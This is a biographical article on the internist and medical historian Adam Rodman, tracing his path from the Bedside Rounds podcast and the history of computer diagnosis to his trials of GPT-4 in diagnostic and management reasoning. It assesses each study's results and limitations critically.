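# Adam Rodman: Internist, Medical Historian and Researcher on AI in Medicine

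## Medical training, hospital practice and teaching

Adam Rodman is a general internist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center (BIDMC), a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston, and an assistant professor at Harvard Medical School. Many doctors first heard of him through Bedside Rounds, his podcast on the history of medicine. Since 2023 he has become a prominent researcher on how large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind ChatGPT, diagnose illness.

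Rodman works as a hospitalist, an internist who mainly treats patients admitted to hospital. Internists treat adults' illnesses without surgery. A hospitalist takes charge of patients when they arrive on the ward, works out what is wrong, calls in specialists where needed and sends the patients home or on to other care. In a teaching hospital, the hospitalist usually leads a team of residents, who are doctors in several years of supervised training after medical school.

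Clinical reasoning is how a doctor gets from a patient's story, examination and tests to a diagnosis and a plan. It includes drawing up a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the illness, usually ranked by likelihood. Rodman's *Can AI Make Medicine More Human?* (2024), an essay for Harvard Medical School's magazine, uses the example of breathlessness. Sudden breathlessness brings to mind a clot in the lungs or a massive heart attack, while breathlessness that has developed over a long time suggests heart failure or interstitial lung disease. Researchers call these stored links between symptoms and diseases "scripts", and doctors refine them with experience. In a talk summarized in the Massachusetts Medical Society's *Towards a Medical Superintelligence*, Rodman drew on work from the 1970s to explain why experts often reach the right diagnosis sooner than novices.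 Experts have richer scripts and do much of their thinking quickly and intuitively, rather than going through more steps.

Fast thinking also leads to predictable errors. Rodman points to studies in emergency departments, where doctors were less likely to test for a clot in the lungs if someone had mentioned a history of heart failure. This is anchoring bias, the tendency to give early information more weight than later information. He recalls that when he trained, in the early 2010s, this psychological account of diagnosis dominated his field, and the idea that a computer could model such a messy process seemed close to science fiction. People who wanted to improve diagnosis therefore focused on educating doctors, as Rodman did for most of the next decade.

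A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. GPT-4, which OpenAI put into ChatGPT in March 2023, is the most important LLM in Rodman's early research. He thinks the statistical associations inside such a model resemble a doctor's scripts, and that this is probably why it can diagnose at all. This is more an analogy than a demonstrated mechanism, and he grants that the models have no experience of the real world.

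### Degrees and residency

Before studying medicine, Rodman earned a bachelor's degree in history with highest honors at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (2003 to 2007), according to *Adam Rodman MD*, his profile on Doximity, a professional network for doctors. He then earned a master's degree in public health, in international health and development, at Tulane University in New Orleans (2009 to 2013) and graduated from its medical school in 2013.

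The Harvard Gazette's *Machine healing* (2025) opens with a story from Rodman's second year of medical school, when he went to the library to research an illness that had stumped a patient's doctors. He searched the catalog, copied research papers and shared them with the team. By his account, the papers made a big difference to the patient's care, and his colleagues praised his work as evidence-based medicine, or care based on published research and not only on habit or authority. The

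 work took him two hours. He says he can now do the same in 15 seconds with OpenEvidence, a phone app that searches the medical literature, drafts a summary and lists the most important sources while he is still with the patient.

The Harvard Gazette dates this to the 2000s, but a student who graduated from a four-year medical course in 2013, as Rodman did, would have been in the second year in 2010–11. This small error matters to the comparison because PubMed, the free online index of medical papers, was more than a decade old by then. The two hours were presumably spent picking out, fetching and reading the right papers, which are also the steps the app shortens.

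Rodman was a resident in internal medicine at Oregon Health and Science University (OHSU) in Portland from 2013 to 2016. Doximity lists two teaching awards from there in 2015, as well as case reports, which residents commonly present at conferences. One report, "Not a Lucky Rabbit's Foot", described a joint infection with the bacterium that causes tularemia, a disease people can catch from rabbits. Rodman writes on the page for the podcast Bedside Rounds that it also dates from these years.

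He has since described residency as a poor system that still shapes how doctors think. "In residency you make a ton of mistakes, but you learn from those mistakes," he told the Harvard Gazette. He credits that experience with his ability to see where an AI's answer falls short and take the diagnosis further. He wonders how students will develop that ability if software does this work for them from the start.

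### Botswana

During his residency, Rodman did an elective in Botswana in 2015 through a program that BIDMC ran jointly with OHSU. He returned in 2016–17 for further training after residency, as a BIDMC fellow in global health. He spent half the year as a supervising physician in Boston and half in the same role at Scottish Livingstone Hospital, a district hospital in Molepolole. His account of the year in BIDMC's *Department of Medicine Annual Report 2017* is warm, as accounts in annual reports tend to be, but it is specific about the work.

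In cold weather he did his ward rounds in a winter coat and gloves, because the staff kept the windows open to stop tuberculosis from spreading. Drugs and equipment ran short, so he scrounged and improvised kits for essential procedures such as lumbar puncture, which draws fluid from around the spinal cord, and thoracentesis, which drains fluid from around the lungs. Because the hospital had no clinical pharmacists, he prepared each intravenous drug himself, doing about five minutes of arithmetic before mixing it and connecting it to a drip counter. Patients phoned him at home or came to the ward unannounced for follow-up.

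The hospital did have a fair amount of diagnostic equipment. BIDMC's *Training in Global Health Medicine* lists blood counts, basic chemistry, liver and clotting tests, HIV tests, microbiology, plain X-rays, and ultrasound, which the physicians often perform themselves at the bedside. The list does not include CT or MRI scanning. A doctor there has to rely more on the history, the examination and a small set of tests than a colleague in Boston does.

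Rodman emphasized what the two hospitals had in common, which was mostly teaching. In Molepolole he supervised Botswanan interns and medical officers (the general doctors who provide most of the country's care), as well as American residents on month-long electives. He also ran a project to improve the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with early goal-directed therapy, in which doctors treat aggressively in the first hours and aim for set targets for measures such as blood pressure. The data went to a conference of the International Society for Quality in Healthcare. He gives no outcome figures in the BIDMC account, so it is unclear whether more patients survived.

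In Botswana, most doctors begin independent practice after a single year of internship. When the health ministry and its partners set out to design a national curriculum for that year, Peluso, Tapela and colleagues (2018), in *Building Health System Capacity through Medical Education*, asked interns at Scottish Livingstone what they needed. Rodman was one of the 15 authors. Over one week in October 2015, a single investigator interviewed all 14 interns at the hospital. The interns rated existing and proposed kinds of teaching on five-point scales and said which topics they encountered too much or too little.

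Of the 14 interns, 13 wanted more on medical emergencies and 11 wanted more on non-communicable diseases, while only two thought they saw too little HIV and only one too little tuberculosis. Twelve said they had too little teaching on how to recognize cognitive biases in medicine, which Rodman's field was studying in America. The interns strongly preferred structured case discussions to the other proposed formats. In these discussions, a group uses a patient's case to work through an approach to a symptom or test result. The interns rated them 4.71 out of 5, compared with 2.36 for self-education modules. Thirteen wanted a curriculum built around symptoms rather than organs. One explained, "Patients come with symptoms, not with 'I have a kidney problem.'"

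The answers were clear enough to guide the curriculum's planners, but fourteen people at one hospital cannot represent a country's interns, and preferring a format does not show that people learn more from it. Peluso and colleagues planned to pilot the resulting curriculum and then extend it nationally.

### The hospitalist post and the Harvard rank

Rodman joined BIDMC's Department of Medicine as a hospitalist in 2017, directly after his fellowship. According to BIDMC, the hospitalist group had more than 200 physicians in 2024, and its members led most of the hospital's teaching programs in internal medicine. Within a year of joining, Rodman was nominated for a Harvard Medical School teaching prize. He was an instructor at Harvard in 2023 and an assistant professor by October 2024.

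In his magazine essay, Rodman writes that when he comes on service with his residents, the full text of his patients' charts is longer than *Moby-Dick*, and pages or chat messages interrupt the doctors every few minutes. He also mentions admitting five patients in a row at two in the morning on a pot of coffee. He argues that no human being can realistically manage that load, and that errors of reasoning result. This hospitalist's view of diagnosis differs from that of a consultant who sees one puzzling case at leisure.

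### iMED and the Digital Education Track

By the time Rodman joined the faculty, residents were learning much of their medicine from podcasts, online videos and social media, but few people had studied whether or how this worked. He founded the iMED Initiative (Innovations in Media and Education Delivery) with Shreya Trivedi, another general internist at BIDMC and the editor-in-chief of the medical podcast Core IM. The initiative studies how digital technologies affect medical learning, according to the Massachusetts Medical Society's *Spring Oration Bios* (2026). It also runs an annual conference where medical educators learn digital skills, according to The Blood Project's *Adam Rodman*, a biography on a teaching site about blood diseases.

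The same biography credits Rodman as a cofounder of the Digital Education Track in BIDMC's internal medicine residency and calls it the first long-running curriculum of its kind in an American residency. People usually supply such biographies themselves, so the claim that it was first deserves some caution. According to BIDMC's *Digital Education Track*, residents apply in December of their first year and, if accepted, start the following July and stay for two years. They begin with a week-long bootcamp on the theory of medical education and basic technical skills. They then meet about half a day a month to take classes with local and visiting teachers and to work on their own project, which they record and produce over a year. In the final year, they make a larger digital product or do a research study.

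BIDMC says the residents' podcasts, distributed through Core IM and the American College of Physicians, reach more than 50,000 listeners an episode. The track now also aims to teach the basics of medical AI and how to learn with it.

iMED's founders have also studied residents' habits directly. Trivedi, Rodman and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the right combination for self-directed learning*, held eight online focus groups in May and June 2020 with 23 residents from two programs. The residents said that a feeling of what they "should know" first drove them to study outside work. Whether they stuck with a podcast or a video series depended on how it fitted into their lives, how much mental energy they had left and how much effort it took to get started. Growing confidence, and friends who used the same material, kept them at it.

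Focus groups can bring out reasons but not how common they are, so the group then ran a survey. *How much time do internal medicine residents spend on self-directed learning* (Trivedi, Artino and colleagues, 2025), with Rodman as third author, reports the results. Between October 2021 and April 2022, the group wrote to all 1,126 internal medicine residents in ten American programs, and 783 (69.5%) replied. The group asked residents how many hours a week they had spent on each of eight kinds of resource during their last rotation, and which they found most useful. The questionnaire defined self-directed learning as something "you do for yourself", not assigned by anyone and not done while caring for a patient.

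The residents reported studying for an average of 18.2 hours a week, but a minority with very high estimates pulled that figure up. The median was 10.5 hours, and the standard deviation was larger than the average. Reported study time varied with the type of program, but not significantly with year of training, type of rotation or hours of clinical work. Residents in the three community-based programs, which have looser ties to a medical school or university hospital, averaged 26.5 hours, compared with 16.3 in the other programs. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that some of these residents, particularly graduates of foreign medical schools, feel pressure to stand out when they apply for specialist training.

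| Resource | Average hours a week | Residents who ranked it most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support tools (such as UpToDate) | 5.2 | 52% |
| Question banks | 2.5 | 17% |
| Podcasts | 2.1 | 10% |
| Textbooks | 1.2 | 4% |

A minority of residents named podcasts, the medium in which both iMED founders work, as their favorite resource, though 41% placed them among their top three. Third-year residents had 1.9 times the odds of using podcasts that first-year residents had, but the confidence interval (1.05 to 3.56) only just excludes no difference. Residents who liked podcasts best were the most likely to say that their chosen resource made them comfortable with uncertainty, while 45% of those who preferred textbooks felt overwhelmed after using them. Because each group rated its own favorite, these answers cannot show that podcasts make residents comfortable or that textbooks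 overwhelm them. The survey did not test what residents had learned.

The first row of the table, for decision support tools, is the hardest to interpret. Doctors mostly consult these online references in the middle of a case, and the questionnaire told residents to leave out that use. Yet Trivedi and colleagues explain the tools' high ranking by the value of looking things up as questions arise during patient care. Some residents may well have counted those look-ups, which would make the 5.2 hours and the total too high. The survey also closed about seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

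## Medical historian and podcaster, 2014 to 2023

Rodman started the podcast *Bedside Rounds* in 2014 because he wanted some inspiration during what he later described as a low period in his residency. A typical episode covers one story or question from the history of medicine. Rodman narrates from a script, quotes at length from old papers and textbooks, and lists his sources in the notes. Episodes have covered milk sickness on the American frontier, the split between medicine and dentistry, and the origin of the word "scut". He suspended the show in March 2020 as COVID-19 spread, then returned that June with a series on how hydroxychloroquine became a great hope against the virus, starting with the tree bark that first cured malaria.

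By September 2018 he was working with the American College of Physicians (ACP), the internists' professional body. After listening to an episode, ACP members can take a short quiz to earn credit towards the continuing education that American doctors must complete. They need 66% to pass and can try as often as they like. Rodman wrote that he made no money from the show. In a friendly introduction to the 2022 lecture that became Rodman's *Problems*, Gurpreet Dhaliwal, a San Francisco internist well known for his diagnostic skill, gave an unaudited figure of about 30,000 listeners a month for each episode.

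Rodman's podcast, *Bedside Rounds*, seems to have stopped in 2023. Apple's page lists it as active from 2014 to 2023, with 86 episodes, including unnumbered extras (the numbering ends at 74). In June 2026 the newest episode on ACP's *Bedside Rounds Podcast* page was still "R2D2", from September 2023. ACP had announced a companion episode, "C3PO", but the page doesn't list it. Even so, Leverett House's *Dr. Adam Rodman*, a biography on the site of a Harvard student residence, still called him the show's host in mid-2026.

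### How doctors know things

Rodman's main interests as a historian are epistemology, the study of what counts as knowledge and how people come by it, and nosology, the classification of diseases. In *Reading Medical History*, Rodman (2019) writes that he distrusts general histories of medicine because they give the impression that each innovation led neatly to the next, while the record he found when researching the podcast was far messier. He recommends the philosopher Michel Foucault's *The Birth of the Clinic*, though he thinks its history falls short of modern standards. He takes from it the idea of an episteme, an unconscious approach to knowledge that limits how doctors see patients and disease. Doctors in early 19th-century Paris came to define disease by the damage they found in organs, and Rodman thinks medicine arguably still works this way.

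"I Know Nothing", from October 2019, which he first gave as a lecture at BIDMC, is his broadest treatment of the subject. According to the notes from Bedside Rounds (2019), he sets out a historical framework of the ways doctors have claimed to know things, with examples that include citrus fruit, leeches, water pumps and 1970s computer programs. "Hero Worship", two months later, was about William Osler, whom doctors often call the father of modern medicine. Rodman distinguished the man, who worked amid rapid scientific change around 1900, from the legend, and asked why doctors a century later were so attached to the legend.

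Rodman's account of a wartime tuberculosis study shows more clearly how he works. He gave it, with rounded numbers, on Proto (2023), a podcast from Massachusetts General Hospital. The US Army wanted to know which of four kinds of chest X-ray was best for screening soldiers, so researchers took all four kinds of about 400 patients and staff at two veterans' hospitals. Five lung specialists judged whether each of the roughly 1,600 films showed tuberculosis, then read them again two weeks later. The four methods performed about equally well. But the statistician, Jacob Yerushalmy, noticed that the specialists often disagreed with one another, and that one disagreed with himself on half of his second readings.

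Yerushalmy reanalyzed the films using two measures that medical students still learn. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Calculating either requires knowing who has the disease, but Yerushalmy could rely only on agreement among the same fallible readers. This problem can also make a better test look worse. If a CT scan finds tuberculosis that an old X-ray missed, a study that treats the X-ray as the truth will count the CT result as a false alarm. Another statistician, Jerzy Neyman, argued that the problem applied to every diagnosis and that doctors should therefore think in probabilities instead of yes or no.

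Rodman cites a study in which about half the patients with signs of pneumonia on an X-ray had none on a CT scan, while about half of those with a clear X-ray did have signs on CT. He therefore tells his own patients that he is deciding whether pneumonia is likely enough to justify the risks of antibiotics. He thinks some diseases are more clearly defined than others. Many cancers have fairly firm boundaries because pathologists can see them under a microscope, though even pathologists disagree. Lupus and most psychiatric diagnoses have much looser boundaries.

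His favorite example of a changing classification is kidney disease. In the 19th century, doctors first called it renal dropsy, for the swelling they could see, and then Bright's disease, which they defined by damage to the kidney. In the 20th century they began to define it by how well the kidneys filter the blood. This definition had little practical use until dialysis arrived and doctors needed a way to decide who should have it. He argues that all three definitions described something real, and that doctors changed them as what they could do for patients changed.

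"Problems" applies the same approach to medical notes. Rodman cites research showing that residents spent over half the day at a computer and less than a tenth of it with patients, and that American clinic notes were four or five times as long as those in other rich countries. He traces much of this to Larry Weed, who reorganized the medical record around a list of the patient's problems. He argues that the way doctors write notes shapes how they think about patients, so blaming the computer misses an older cause.

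### The history of computer diagnosis

In his 2024 magazine essay, Rodman starts the history of diagnostic computing with leeches in 1820s Paris, where doctors routinely bled patients with pneumonia. Pierre-Charles-Alexandre Louis compared the records of patients bled early with those of patients bled later, and found that the early group died at a far higher rate. Doctors may have bled the sickest patients first, so the comparison alone could not settle whether early bleeding was harmful. Rodman is interested in Louis's method, which used organized records to find a pattern that no doctor could see at the bedside. Louis's contemporaries mostly ignored it.

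Early in the 20th century, Walter Cannon and Richard Cabot introduced the clinicopathologic conference (CPC) at Harvard Medical School, adapting a method from legal education. In a CPC, an expert receives a patient's history, examination and test results and reasons aloud to a diagnosis without knowing the answer. The organizers then reveal the correct diagnosis, which traditionally comes from a pathologist. The format spread around the world, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* still publishes these cases.

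Rodman thinks the CPC rested on the assumption that a diagnosis will follow once someone has collected and organized enough information. The format suited teaching, and later the testing of computers, because every case has an answer. But it leaves out much of a doctor's work, because someone else has already decided what to ask the patient, which findings to trust and which tests to order. Editors also tend to choose cases because they are unusual.

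The first serious attempts at a diagnostic machine came in the 1950s. In *The Database*, an episode from October 2022, Rodman tells the story of Keeve Brodman, a psychiatrist at Cornell who had helped design a wartime questionnaire for screening draftees. Brodman then wrote a general medical questionnaire with 195 yes-or-no questions about symptoms, and Cornell sold more than 250,000 copies. The symptom checklists that patients still fill in developed from it. By 1959 he had a program that matched the answers to 60 diseases. It made 44% of the diagnoses, finding 86% of kidney stones but no breast cysts. Brodman said the machine had derived its disease patterns without help from medical experience. Rodman points out that this was untrue, because the diagnoses it learned from were doctors' judgments. Brodman's company closed in the early 1970s without making a sale.

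Also in 1959, Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted published the paper that Rodman regards as the foundation of both clinical reasoning research and diagnostic AI. They had worked through hundreds of CPCs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In their scheme, a patient's history would go onto punch cards, a computer would print the possible diagnoses in order of probability, and each new test result would change the order. Every confirmed diagnosis would update the underlying statistics to account for new epidemics. They thought the calculation was a job for computers, and Rodman stresses that they never expected doctors to think like this.

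The calculation rests on Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. One way to write it is:

odds after a finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. In records from the English city of Leeds, which Rodman cites in a later episode, 16% of patients who came to hospital with acute abdominal pain had appendicitis, or odds of about 0.19 to 1. Among those whose pain began in the lower right of the abdomen, 60% had it, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Knowing where the pain began therefore multiplied the odds by about eight.

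INTERNIST-I, Rodman's favorite among the early systems, was instead meant to solve CPCs better than any human by imitating one exceptional diagnostician, Jack Myers, the chair of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh.

### AAPHelp

Tim de Dombal, a surgeon, jazz pianist and amateur racing driver, compiled the Leeds records. Rodman made *R2D2* about him with Shani Herzig, a BIDMC researcher and regular guest. Like Yerushalmy, de Dombal began by measuring disagreement. He had several surgeons examine the same patients and found that they agreed fairly well on tenderness but much less on other classic signs, such as rigidity. He then chose to work on acute abdominal pain because surgery usually revealed the true diagnosis, and patients who did not have surgery generally got better.

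His team recorded 42 characteristics for each of 600 patients and wrote a program, AAPHelp, to calculate probabilities from them. The surgeon on duty examined the patient, filled in a standard form and chose a treatment plan before looking at the computer's answer. The computer weighed 4.7 tons, stood 800 meters away and took between 30 seconds and 15 minutes to produce an answer. For one 47-year-old woman with jaundice and intermittent pain, it calculated a 93.2% chance of pancreatitis.

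Rodman reports that in a pilot with 552 patients in 1971 and 1972, AAPHelp was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 79.6% for senior surgeons and 72% for interns. The share of operations that were unnecessary fell from 25% to 6–7%. The share of appendicitis patients who had an abscess or a burst appendix by the time they reached surgery fell from 40% before the pilot to 4–5%.

The pilot was not randomized. De Dombal compared his results with those of earlier years, so other changes since then could have contributed to the improvement. Rodman credits the algorithm, partly because errors rose again after de Dombal removed the terminal. That rise is good evidence that the system as a whole helped, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the program's calculations and how much from the strict form and constant feedback, which may also have made the surgeons more careful.

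De Dombal's next experiment better isolated the effect of the numbers. He asked six residents and six senior doctors to estimate how much each characteristic raised the chance of appendicitis, then showed them where their estimates differed most from his records. Most kept their own estimates, even when they knew which figures came from real patients. When he ran the program again with the doctors' estimates, it did far worse. Rodman concludes that doctors are terrible at judging how likely a disease is before testing, although classes on evidence-based diagnosis still ask students to do that.

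AAPHelp spread to other British hospitals, and the US Navy put it on submarines, which carried medical corpsmen but no doctors. It was less accurate outside Leeds because patients elsewhere had a different mix of diseases and described their symptoms differently, a problem now known as spectrum bias. It also did worse than doctors when abdominal pain was caused by a condition outside the short list it was built for.

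In the 2024 essay, Rodman reports that in a later trial at several hospitals, unnecessary operations fell by almost half, errors fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, and deaths fell by 22%. He calls this trial randomized, which would make it much stronger evidence than the pilot, but gives no details of its design.

De Dombal preferred to call his program "decision support" and did not think it was an artificial intelligence. He compared it to R2-D2, the *Star Wars* robot that supplies the right information at the right time. Herzig suggested that doctors might end up like C-3PO, the robot that translates between people and machines.

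### Psychology and the doubts of 2022

No general diagnostic machine followed, and Rodman cites a 2012 review that found such systems had improved little since the late 1980s. Meanwhile, researchers had begun to study how doctors think. In "The Database", Dhaliwal describes how psychologists in the 1970s asked doctors to reason aloud and found that they formed hypotheses early and then tested them. But a doctor who did this well for joint diseases might do it badly for skin diseases, so the method alone could not explain expertise. Researchers then studied memory and found that medical students recalled random details better than experienced doctors did. The experts did well when the facts came in a meaningful order, because they stored their knowledge as scripts.

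In his essay, Rodman says this helps explain why early diagnostic AI failed, because its designers had misunderstood how doctors reason. That is hard to reconcile with AAPHelp, which did better than the surgeons even though its method was nothing like a doctor's reasoning. A simpler explanation is that de Dombal had reliable counts for a handful of conditions, and nobody had them for all of medicine.

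At the end of "The Database", a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Rodman said that the ideas behind replacing doctors with machines were more than a century old and that "they've been tested and they don't work." He thought these ideas reduced medicine to collecting facts, when doctors have to apply general knowledge to individual patients.

The last chapter of his first book, *Short Cuts: Medicine*, contains similar doubts. The publisher describes the book as a series of questions, including whether AI will ever replace doctors, with brief answers by experts, graphics and glossaries. Rodman calls it an intellectual overview of medical history, the kind of book he had warned readers about in 2019. He recalls that he was optimistic about the new machine-learning tools but felt their supporters drastically underestimated how complex diagnosis is. He says the book came out a few months before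 ChatGPT, which would mean 2022, but a bookseller's listing gives August 17, 2023. Perhaps he was remembering when he finished writing it.

In "R2D2," which Rodman recorded in 2023, Herzig asked whether computers might one day make doctors unnecessary. Rodman replied that until three months earlier he had seen no point in considering the question, but that now "we need to actually test it."

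## The move into research on large language models, 2022 to 2024

Two earlier language models had left Rodman unconvinced. In his 2024 magazine essay, he recalls using GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. It could write eerie and sometimes absurd poetry, but he didn't see how its associations between words could help with diagnosis, and he is "rather embarrassed" to have missed this. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he tried it on clinical cases. It seemed to show flashes of insight, but it often hallucinated, or invented facts. Its context window, the amount of text it could process at once, was also too small for it to be useful to a doctor.

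Rodman changed his mind in March 2023, when he tested GPT-4. He gave it a complex case and found no obvious hallucinations. Then he tried one of his own cases, which he had at first misdiagnosed. He removed the identifying details from his summary, which recorded his thinking while he was managing the patient, and asked GPT-4 for a list of possible diagnoses. It put the correct diagnosis first and his mistaken one second. He wondered how the patient's care would have changed if he had had the tool six months earlier.

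The test favored the model, since Rodman had already missed the case and the model could not do worse. He writes that he wasn't going to be swayed by one anecdote, and he set up an experiment with two fellow internists, Zahir Kanjee and Byron Crowe.

### The 2023 JAMA study

For *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge* (2023), Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman used CPCs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as Ledley and Lusted had in the 1950s. They started with 80 cases from 2021 and 2022, then dropped four that were not diagnostic puzzles and six that were too long for a single chat, which left 70. After working out a standard prompt on seven newer cases, they pasted in each case up to the start of the expert's discussion and asked the model for a ranked list of diagnoses.

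GPT-4's first diagnosis was correct in 27 of the 70 cases (39%), and its list included the correct diagnosis in 45 (64%). The lists were long, averaging nine diagnoses, but the correct one, when included, was usually near the top.

Kanjee and Crowe also graded each list from 0 to 5 for accuracy and usefulness, and Rodman settled their disagreements. For a heart infection caused by the bacterium *Listeria*, GPT-4's first suggestion was Lyme disease of the heart, and its list earned a 4 for coming very close. GPT-4 mistook a rare form of the muscle and skin disease dermatomyositis for a fungal infection, and that list earned a 0. The average was 4.2. The two graders gave the same score in 66% of cases. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.57. Researchers usually call that moderate agreement, so the average grade is less reliable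 than the count of correct diagnoses.

Some errors in the design probably had opposite effects on GPT-4's measured performance. The prompts left out some important diagnostic information, so Kanjee and colleagues think they underestimated the model. But most of its training data dated from September 2021 or earlier, and could have included some of the earliest cases.

In a 2022 study that used a cruder measure, two older diagnostic programs found the right answer in 58% to 68% of such cases. GPT-4 therefore roughly equaled the specialized programs, which was surprising for a general text model with no extra medical training.

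In his essay, Rodman went further and wrote that the study had found GPT-4 "far better than even the best human physicians." The study did not test any physicians. Later in 2023, *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, by McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues at Google, compared physicians with a different model on 302 CPCs, including the same 70. Twenty American internists, with a median of nine years' experience, listed up to ten diagnoses per case without looking anything up. Their lists included the right diagnosis in 33.6% of cases, compared with 59.1% for Google's model, which did not have the images and laboratory tables that the doctors could see.

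GPT-4 would very likely have beaten those internists too. But they were generalists, and nearly half the cases came from outside internal medicine. Nobody tested the best diagnosticians, such as the experts who discuss these cases at the conferences, so Rodman's claim about them has no direct support. The internists improved to 44.4% with search engines and reference works, and to 51.7% with Google's model, but the model working alone still scored higher.

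*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 88.6% of the same 70 cases, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. Newer models have since outperformed both.

### From answers to reasoning

Rodman soon found this kind of test unsatisfying. He said in Healio's *Q&A* (2024) that doctors mostly sort through conflicting information and weigh dangerous possibilities, such as a heart attack, against common ones, such as acid reflux, rather than spend their days diagnosing "zebras", medical slang for rare diseases.

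He and his colleagues therefore gave 21 attending physicians, who were fully trained, and 18 residents one written case each, presented in four stages. GPT-4 worked through all 20 cases in the set. On a ten-point scale for how well a doctor documents clinical reasoning, GPT-4 had a median score of 10, the attendings 9 and the residents 8. But it was only about as good as the doctors at reaching the right diagnosis and at including diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss. Rodman found its answers a bit unfocused and said that it reasoned incorrectly more often than the doctors, though only in minor ways.

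Rodman told Healio that researchers now needed to learn how AI changes doctors' reasoning, whether it can handle unedited hospital records, and how it performs in trials with real patients. By then he and a group at Stanford had run a trial of how doctors reason with GPT-4.

### Trials of doctors using GPT-4

In late 2023, the group recruited 50 physicians, roughly half of them residents, through Stanford, BIDMC and the University of Virginia. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*) let all of them use ordinary resources such as Google and the reference work UpToDate, and gave a randomly chosen half GPT-4 as well. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. The vignettes came from a set that researchers had used to test diagnostic programs in the 1990s but had never released, so GPT-4 could not have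 learned the answers in training.

For each patient, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, and then chose a final diagnosis and next steps. The final diagnosis counted for only two of the 19 points. Rodman was one of three graders, none of whom knew which physicians had used GPT-4.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval, −4 to 8). The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that this range allows for some benefit or some harm. The trial also found no clear time savings.

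Goh and colleagues then ran GPT-4 on the cases three times without a physician. Its median score was 92%, and it scored an estimated 16 points (2 to 30) higher than the physicians without GPT-4. Most of the points were for plausible alternatives and the evidence for and against them, so the median score is not the percentage of patients GPT-4 diagnosed correctly.

The trial did not test the cause of this gap. Goh and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 did better with their carefully developed prompt than with the physicians' own questions, and that training or ready-made prompts might help. Rodman later helped to test one version of this idea, that the physicians had told the chatbot too little. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* (Siden, Kerman and colleagues, 2025) examined the chat logs from this trial and a later one on management. Some physicians pasted in the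 whole case, some pasted in parts or wrote a summary, and others typed short queries as if into a search engine. No approach was associated with higher scores.

That counts against the simplest explanation, although the physicians chose their own approach and may have differed in other ways. Siden and colleagues suspect that how physicians interpret and use the answers matters more, but none of these trials tested this. One physician they interviewed preferred to write summaries because pasting felt like "outsourcing all of my thinking". In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' diagnostic performance, Sánchez (2026) concludes that researchers cannot tell from a model's accuracy whether doctors benefit from it, and have to measure the doctors directly.

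GPT-4 did help in the group's trial of management reasoning, which is deciding what to do for a patient. For example, if a doctor happens to find a two-centimeter lung nodule that may well be cancer, the right next step could be an immediate biopsy for a patient unlikely to come back, or repeat scans for one with little time left to live. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, took five such cases from a series on the podcast Core IM. Expert panels agreed on which answers deserved credit. Rodman, the paper's last author, helped write the cases and grade the answers.

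The 92 physicians in this trial averaged 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%. The scoring gave credit for every reasonable answer, and few people would list them all, so the low percentages do not mean that everyone failed. It also did not deduct points for wrong answers, which favors anyone who writes more. In the published version, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, adjusting for response length reduces the benefit to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7).

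Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Rodman wanted to know whether the chatbot merely encouraged them to slow down and reflect, according to BIDMC's announcement, *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025). The benefit was still 5.4 points after adjustment for time, so the extra minutes probably don't explain all of it.

The claim in the announcement's subheading that these physicians made "safer decisions" is too strong. The paper reports possible mild-to-moderate harm in 4.0% of answers with GPT-4 and 5.3% without it, but possible severe harm in 7.7% and 7.5%, respectively. Answers with a high likelihood of harm were slightly more common with GPT-4.

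The review *Calibrated Reliance* cautions that the tasks, the information, the scoring or the way physicians used the chatbot could explain why GPT-4 appeared to help with management but not with diagnosis. The two results may not conflict. The trials used different scales, but the confidence interval in the smaller, diagnostic trial includes a benefit as large as the one in the management trial.

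*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a modified chatbot, a version of GPT-4 instructed to generate its own opinion, compare it with the physician's, and comment on where the two agreed and differed. Rodman was one of 17 authors, though the project was mainly Stanford's. Seventy physicians used the chatbot on the vignettes from the first trial, with the same scoring. Those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who answered first and then consulted it averaged 82%. The comparison figure of 75% was the second group's average before consulting the AI.

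That group was therefore compared with its own first attempt, and a second look at a case might help even without AI. The group that saw the AI's opinion first is a better comparison because it consisted of different physicians. Still, participants in this trial had more experience with chatbots than those in 2023, so the new design may not fully explain the better result.

| Trial | Physicians | Ordinary resources | With GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
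|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (Goh and colleagues) | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management (Goh and colleagues) | 92 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Collaborative diagnosis (Everett and colleagues) | 70 | 75% | 85% or 82% | 87% |

*The first row gives medians and the others give averages. The management scores use a different scale.*

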